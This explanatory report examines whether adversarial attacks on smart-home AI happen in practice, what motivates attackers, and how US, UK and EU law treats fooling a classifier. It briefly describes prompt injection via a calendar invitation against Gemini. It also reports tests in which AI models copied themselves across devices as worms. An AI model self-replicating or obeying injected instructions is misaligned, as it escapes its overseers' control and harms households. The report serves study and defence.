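PINs and confirmations can't help when an attack works by preventing a response, such as by hiding an intruder from a camera. The household then needs a second way to detect the intruder. Suppose a patch hides people from a camera 74% of the time, and a door contact misses 1% of openings for unrelated reasons. If either device can set off the alarm, the intruder gets in unnoticed about 0.7% of the time. If both must detect the intruder, that rises to about 74%. For unlocking a door, however, requiring both a recognised face and a PIN is safer than accepting either. An alarm that either device can trigger will also go off by mistake more often, so the household might let only the door contact sound the siren and have the camera send a message.

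## Do real attackers use these methods against homes?

There is little sign so far that attackers use these methods against homes. The main studies of real attacks on AI don't describe anyone using a computed adversarial example to burgle, stalk or defraud a household, although none of them looked specifically at homes. Criminals do take over household devices in large numbers, but they have easier ways to do so than adversarial attacks.

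For most of the methods covered so far, the strongest evidence comes from researchers.

| Method | Strongest evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a camera's password | Real attacks | Someone got into 12,324 surveillance cameras this way |
| Hidden instructions for a language model | Researchers' tests on a product | A calendar invitation made Gemini raise an apartment's shutters |
| Ultrasound or laser commands | Researchers' tests on products | A laser commanded a Google Home through a closed window |
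| Heating a motion sensor with a laser | Researchers' tests on products | False detections on 15 wireless cameras |
| Patches and patterned clothing | Experiments on research detectors | A camouflage pattern with an average success rate of 86.2% |
| Altered radar, activity or meter readings | Experiments on recorded data | Changed radar data made an empty room look occupied |

### "Real attackers guess"

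At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, some people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

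The researchers then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple, decades-old tricks that still worked against a modern deep learning system.

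However, the sample contains only pages close to the decision boundary. It would miss a page from an attacker who computes a perturbation with a safety margin, because that page would fall well past the boundary. The detector would accept it with confidence, and no expert would check it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can prove it yet.

The answer also depends on what counts as an adversarial example. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* lists a real incident in which "adversarial examples were identified in the logs" of a commercial phishing detector. In its broad sense, the term includes a page that someone alters by hand to fool a classifier, just as it includes a misspelled spam email. There is no good evidence of criminals using the calculations that most of the research is about.

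One reason may be that attackers get so little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block bulk attempts such as repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The detector also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message, or even that a trained model was involved.

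Human effort matters too. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

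A home camera is easier to study than Facebook's filter because an attacker can buy one. The work still isn't quick. The team that took apart the Wyze cameras extracted the model but couldn't get it to run properly.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites earlier work for this and doesn't report a new search. It describes blind changes as the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries. The random packet flags in the Cardiff study were blind changes.

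### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with AI whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, or 17.3%. Their descriptions break down as follows:

- Nine were too vague to classify.
- Six were data breaches.
- Four were other conventional attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
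- Three were evasion attacks. One involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. The other two involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
- Two were poisoning attacks. In one, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and sabotaged the labels.

That leaves one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people, and it didn't require any mathematics. The number is only a rough guide because the participants were unpaid volunteers, many of whom the researchers had contacted directly. Also, only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so the others may not have recognised one.

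A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, which is the access needed for a white-box evasion attack. In 34.6% of cases, they could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

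Only 4.8% of companies allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that most of the black-box attacks in the research comparison needed. About 36% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit.

These figures describe access and don't measure how often anyone attacks. A quarter of the participants also skipped at least one of the four questions about access. The percentages may be too low for homes, because household devices probably differ from the systems in the survey. A camera, for example, accepts any picture put in front of it, and a buyer can test it without limit.

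### Ordinary crime against household devices

Criminals are clearly interested in conventional attacks on homes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that a botnet (a network of infected devices under one attacker's control) called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Earlier in 2026, a network linked to the Chinese state took control of 1,500 routers and other devices. The South Korean camera hacking shows that criminals also want what the devices record.

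Academic papers give a poor picture of all this. Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, collected 543 papers published since 2012, of which 253 focused on attacks. They sorted those 253 by the strength of their evidence:

| Type of evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 112 |
| Speculation by groups of experts | 71 |
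| Simulations | 51 |
| Speculation by a paper's own authors | 13 |
| Real-world evidence | 5 |
| Speculation by users | 1 |

Only 2% had real-world evidence, and that category seems to include exploits by security researchers as well as criminals. But conventional attacks on household devices are common. Brown and colleagues cite 77.9 million malware attacks on connected devices in the first half of 2023, up from 57 million a year earlier. A shortage of papers about real adversarial attacks is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen. Police reports and botnet investigations, which document conventional crime that the papers miss, are more informative, and they describe weak passwords and insecure devices.

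### Anthropic's warning about small AI models

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could soon make such attacks more automatic. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves between devices like smart ovens and TV boxes. A program that spreads this way is called a worm. An AI worm would carry or download its own model and could work out how to run on unfamiliar hardware. In one test, a nine-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

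The researchers also bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. The model generated less than half a token per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take more than half an hour.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test of whether a worm planted on one cloud computer could spread to seven others, all set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models managed individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. Leaving notes for later copies raised their success at one task, setting up a model, from 45% to as much as 84%. Anthropic expects small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

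Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had designed the experiment to succeed. The researchers launched the models with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no login. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of hacking, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, since the Kimwolf botnet shows how many badly secured devices there are.

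The worm would also have practical limits. If it doubled every three days, it would need about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million, even if nobody intervened. Stanciuc adds that a network the size of Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips, and that internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate.

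In this scenario, an AI carries out the attack by exploiting conventional weaknesses, not by fooling a classifier, so a strong password or a software fix would help. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts commenting on a separate experiment by Palisade Research were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI spreading on its own.

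### Who would gain from fooling a home's AI?

An attack can be practical for one person and pointless for another. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, built this into a method for rating attacks on AI systems, which asks about one type of attacker at a time and takes account of their skills and resources. They tried it on six applications, such as email security, but not on a smart home. A rough comparison for a home might look like this:

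| Attacker | Skill and budget | Distance | Scale | Reward | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Usually low | At the house | One house per visit | Goods to sell | A hood, a forced door or a house without a camera |
| Abusive partner | Usually low, but knows the household well | Inside, at least for a time | One household | Control over one person | A shared password or an account they set up |
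| Remote criminal | Varies, and can buy tools | Anywhere | Thousands of devices or more | Money, or recordings to sell | Automated password guessing |
| State | High | Anywhere | One target or many | Intelligence, or devices to attack from | Software exploits |

Burglars have the most obvious use for a patterned jacket, but they gain little from it. The jacket may prevent an alert, while a hood hides the burglar's face from anyone who watches the video later.

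An abusive partner often doesn't need to attack anything, because they installed the devices or know the passwords. A more technically skilled partner could keep control even after moving out. In *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) found seven flaws in Matter, a standard that lets smart home devices from different makers work together, and in the software that implements it. An attacker left alone in the home for a while can copy secret keys from a device and hide a small gadget that the other devices accept as genuine. From then on, the attacker can read the sensors, send false readings and operate devices remotely, including some that the household adds later. The researchers tested this on commercial products in a simulated home. The attack requires considerable skill, but it lets the attacker do far more than an adversarial patch would.

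For a remote criminal, scale matters most. If a program tries common passwords on 100,000 cameras and succeeds on only 1%, the criminal gets into 1,000 cameras without leaving home. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fools a camera's AI, can't reach that scale, but a prompt injection emailed in bulk might.

A state would have the resources to compute good adversarial examples. It might use them to get past a sensor in the home of one well-protected person without leaving a trace, though it would usually learn more by exploiting the router.

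### Would better security or cheap AI change this?

Apruzzese and colleagues expect real attackers to choose the easiest method that achieves their goal. That method can change, so adversarial attacks could still matter even while easier ones work.

Suppose a camera alert leads to an arrest in 1% of burglaries, a burglar values avoiding arrest at £20,000, and a patch stops the alert half the time. The patch is then worth

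0.5 × 0.01 × £20,000 = £100 per burglary

If an attack on a home camera's AI costs £2,000 to develop and works at ten houses, it costs £200 per burglary and isn't worthwhile. If an AI assistant cuts the development cost to £500, the attack costs £50 per burglary and becomes worthwhile. AI could make much of the programming far cheaper, such as extracting the camera's model and converting its file format. Even so, the burglar could reliably avoid the alert at no cost by picking a house without a camera.

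Better software security wouldn't necessarily push criminals towards adversarial patches either. Someone guessing passwords from another country can't wear a patterned jacket in front of a home's camera, so if guessing stopped working, they would probably try phishing, prompt injection or a different make of device. Cheap AI also lowers the cost of conventional attacks. AI agents that test malicious code against security products, as in the laboratory uncovered in June 2026, could make evasion much more common through trial and error, which doesn't require computing gradients.

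The value of what a classifier protects may matter more than either change. Spammers learned to evade filters because the filters kept them from reaching customers. Attackers would likewise gain much more from fooling a home's AI if many households let it unlock the front door.

### Why attacks could go unnoticed

When an attack suppresses an alert, the owner has no reason to look for an attack. After a burglary, the household may assume that the camera missed someone, and the police will record a burglary. Companies may also miss attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most weren't equipped to detect or respond to attacks on their machine learning systems. The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack,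 but the answers clustered around 50 and the researchers couldn't use them.

Silence still says something about how common the attacks are. If each attack has an independent probability r of ending up in a public report, the probability of seeing no reports after N attacks is

(1 − r)ᴺ

If each attack has a 1% chance of being reported, there is a 37% chance that 100 attacks would produce no reports. For 1,000 attacks, the chance falls to about 0.004%. An absence of reports would therefore be compatible with occasional use but hard to reconcile with widespread use, unless almost nobody could recognise an attack.

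A failure to detect attacks could also explain the lack of reported cases better for some attacks than for others. Residents would probably notice if their shutters opened by themselves or a speaker announced that it was unlocking the door. They are much less likely to notice a missing alert or a heating bill that is slightly too high.

Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. Home cameras could make a useful start by recording continuously and storing the detector's scores with the video. After a burglary, an investigator could check whether the "person" score stayed unusually low while the intruder was clearly visible. The investigator could then cover the pattern on the intruder's clothing in the stored frames and rerun the detector.

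## Does the law treat fooling a classifier as hacking, and what must manufacturers do?

Guessing a camera's password is clearly hacking under US and UK law. Playing a hidden command to somebody's smart speaker probably is too, at least in the UK. It is unsettled whether wearing an adversarial patch in front of a camera counts as hacking, and no well-known court decision deals with it. Manufacturers have few binding duties to make household classifiers harder to fool. As of December 2026, EU law requires them to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but most of its duties to prevent and repair flaws start at least a year later.

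### Three acts under two hacking laws

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) divides the conduct it prohibits into seven kinds, two of which matter most here. The first is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. The second is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The law defines damage broadly, to include corrupting data or other information and making a program or system unavailable.

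The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also has two relevant offences. Section 1 covers making a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers knowingly unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about whether the act will do so.

| Act | US law | UK law |
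|---|---|---|
| Guessing a camera's password and watching the rooms | Settled: unauthorised access | Settled: section 1 |
| Playing a hidden command to a speaker | Arguable, and stronger if the attacker gets past a voice check or PIN | Strong case under section 1, but untested |
| Wearing an adversarial patch | Weak case for access, disputed case for damage | Arguable under section 3, but untested |

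The US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police officer in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access because that part of the computer was open to him, regardless of why he used it.

A password is clearly a closed gate, but a speaker that obeys any voice has no obvious gate, even though its owner never meant to let a stranger control it with a laser. The Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a rule or a contract. The result may also depend on the command. An attacker who makes the speaker read out a calendar obtains information, but one who only unlocks the door may not, so a prosecutor might have to rely on the damage offence instead. The UK's section 1 avoids this problem because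 making the speaker run a program counts as access, even if the attacker learns nothing.

### Is wearing a patch hacking?

The person in the patterned jacket doesn't log in to the camera or get any information from it. Musser and colleagues note that many parts of the CFAA depend on unauthorised access, which many adversarial attacks may not need. The remaining question is whether fooling the camera counts as damage under the Act.

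*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) compares somebody who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who wears makeup to get past a shop's face recognition. The CFAA might treat them alike, because both have arguably transmitted information to trick a computer, even though the shoplifter has every right to wear makeup and nobody has a right to alter a stop sign.

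*Van Buren*, which came three years later, makes this reading harder to defend. The Court described damage under the CFAA as technological harm, such as corrupted files. The jacket corrupts no files, and the camera records an accurate picture but labels it wrongly. A prosecutor could reply that the owner has lost an alert, which is also information, but by that argument a burglar who avoided an alert by hiding behind an umbrella would also have caused damage under the CFAA.

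UK law may reach further, because section 3 mentions the reliability of data. The main obstacle is consent, since a household with a doorbell camera expects it to film anyone who approaches. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. A court might decide that a household likewise consents to filming visitors, but not to a pattern designed to defeat the detector. If so, selling such patterns to likely burglars could also be an offence, because section 3A covers supplying tools for computer misuse.

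In an April 2023 report, Musser and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants advised against new laws to punish attacks on AI "at this time". A crime of "AI hacking" could easily cover too much, as the CFAA has, and malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws. The participants preferred to see what the courts would do. Their advice predates the 2025 experiments on Gemini, but the CFAA's existing wording fits prompt injection fairly well, because a calendar invitation that makes an assistant hand over the victim's emails transmits instructions and obtains information.

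Broad hacking laws also affect the people who test these products. Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA* introduced a 2020 paper warning that researchers who attack commercial AI systems could break the CFAA. The risk has fallen since *Van Buren*, and in May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Testing a camera one owns also carries less legal risk than sending thousands of queries to a company's server.

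### Burglary, fraud and wasted electricity

A burglar can go to prison whether or not wearing the jacket counts as hacking. In England and Wales, someone who enters a building as a trespasser intending to steal commits burglary, whether they broke the camera, fooled it or the house had none. US states have their own definitions, which generally depend on unlawful entry and criminal intent. The jacket might help to prove that the burglar planned the crime.

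Fraud law can cover lies told to machines. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation counts even if it is made to a device that responds without human involvement. Wearing patterned glasses to pass as a resident could be fraud if the wearer acts dishonestly to gain money or property. The Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence to dishonestly cause electricity to be wasted, which might apply to a stranger who uses a laser to switch on a heater. A former partner who repeatedly deceives someone's devices could face harassment or stalking charges.

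These laws probably don't cover a person who wears a patch on a public pavement and does nothing else. Only people who think the wearer should be punished would call this a gap, and many others would say the wearer is protecting their own privacy.

### The AI Act names adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against with measures suited to the risks. The article does not specify how large a change to an input a system must withstand, or how accurate it must remain under attack. Technical standards will have to supply these details, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses how current machine learning research could inform them.

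Few household products are likely to count as high-risk. Under one route, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the first condition. AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

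The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give household examples. A thermostat that learns a family's routine isn't high-risk if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills, so an attack like SHATTER, which doubled a simulated household's energy costs, wouldn't make it high-risk. AI that tunes the flame in a gas appliance could be a safety component if a fault might release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Smart door locks may also qualify, depending on their design. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

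A security camera is harder to classify. The definition of a safety component includes preventing risks to property, and a manufacturer may well advertise its camera as protection against burglars. But wireless cameras are radio equipment, and their makers can normally assess electrical and physical safety themselves. Under the July amendments, outside assessments required solely for reasons other than health and safety also do not count. An ordinary home camera therefore probably won't be classed as high-risk under this route.

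The other route is a list of sensitive uses that includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. A doorbell that announces visitors by name might count. The list excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so it would leave out many face-recognition locks.

Either way, Article 15 doesn't apply to any household product yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date unless they significantly change its design.

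### Duties for connected products in general

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers most connected household devices, whether or not they contain AI. Its broad definition of a vulnerability, a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, doesn't require anyone to gain access. Under the July amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

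| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to a fooled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment rules on cybersecurity | Apply from 1 August 2025 to 11 December 2027 | Protect networks and personal data and guard against fraud, but don't require accurate detection |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies since 11 September 2026 | May cover a patch that criminals use |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and repair | Starts on 11 December 2027 | Probably covers some AI flaws, but how many is unclear |
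| AI Act, Article 15 | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Names adversarial examples, but only for high-risk systems |
| UK consumer device rules | Apply since 29 April 2024 | Don't mention classifiers |
| California's connected device law | Applies since 1 January 2020 | Requires reasonable protection against unauthorised access |

The UK rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, have three main requirements. Manufacturers can't use universal default passwords. They must publish a contact for security reports. They must also state the minimum period for which a product will get security updates, but the rules don't require any particular length. These rules would have helped against the attacker who tried "admin" on thousands of cameras, but not against the jacket.

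The requirements come from a longer standard, ETSI EN 303 645, published by the European standards organisation ETSI. It sets out basic security for consumer devices in 13 groups of provisions. One provision says that software should validate the data it receives through user interfaces and networks. A picture of a patterned jacket would pass this check even if the pattern was designed to fool a classifier. A newer standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

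The US has no general cybersecurity law for consumer products. Musser and colleagues note that courts have rarely ruled on whether a company is liable for poor security, so the standard of care is unclear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, though its authority over weak security is open to dispute. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate tricks against AI is as "unfair" as poor security in general. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, of claiming without adequate evidence that photos and videos couldn't fool the software.

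### Must a camera maker report or repair a published patch?

Suppose that in December 2026 researchers publish a printable patch that hides people from a popular home camera. They tested it on cameras they had bought, and nobody has used it in a crime.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the manufacturer to report this. The duty applies only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The Act's introductory text also exempts flaws found through good-faith testing.

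Suppose police arrest a burglar wearing the patch, and the victim's stored video shows him walking past a camera that sent no alert. On a literal reading, a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in the product. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer would then have to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the burglary and a fuller account within 72 hours.

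The manufacturer must submit its final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, a camera maker that gets its detector from a supplier has to report only exploitation in its own product, but must also tell the supplier about the flaw. A news story about the burglary could be enough to start the reporting period, according to the same summary.

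This reading isn't settled. The manufacturer could argue that the burglar never breached the camera's security, and that the Act's introductory text gives weak authentication as its example of an exploited flaw. But the definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention access. A cautious manufacturer would send the report, since an unnecessary warning has few downsides.

The Act doesn't yet require a repair. For cameras sold from 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay during a support period of normally at least five years. The duty mostly doesn't apply to cameras sold earlier, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Retraining the detector might stop only this one adversarial patch, and the Act doesn't specify how much improvement would be enough.

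From the same date, the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on a risk assessment. The Act calls a flaw exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. Without this limit, every adversarial example would count, and hardly any camera with a neural network could be sold. An adversarial patch that works on most garden paths would probably meet the test, but one that works only at one angle in a laboratory may not.

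Other laws may matter sooner. EU sellers must already supply updates that keep smart goods in line with the sales contract, so a buyer could argue that a camera sold as a person detector should detect people in patterned jackets. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries and damaged property, but it is less clear whether they cover stolen jewellery.

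In the UK, the manufacturer must publish a contact so the researchers can report the flaw, but the consumer device rules don't require it to fix the detector. In the US, much would depend on the manufacturer's advertising. The FTC would be more likely to act against a company that promised its camera would never miss a person than against one that told buyers to fit a door sensor as well.
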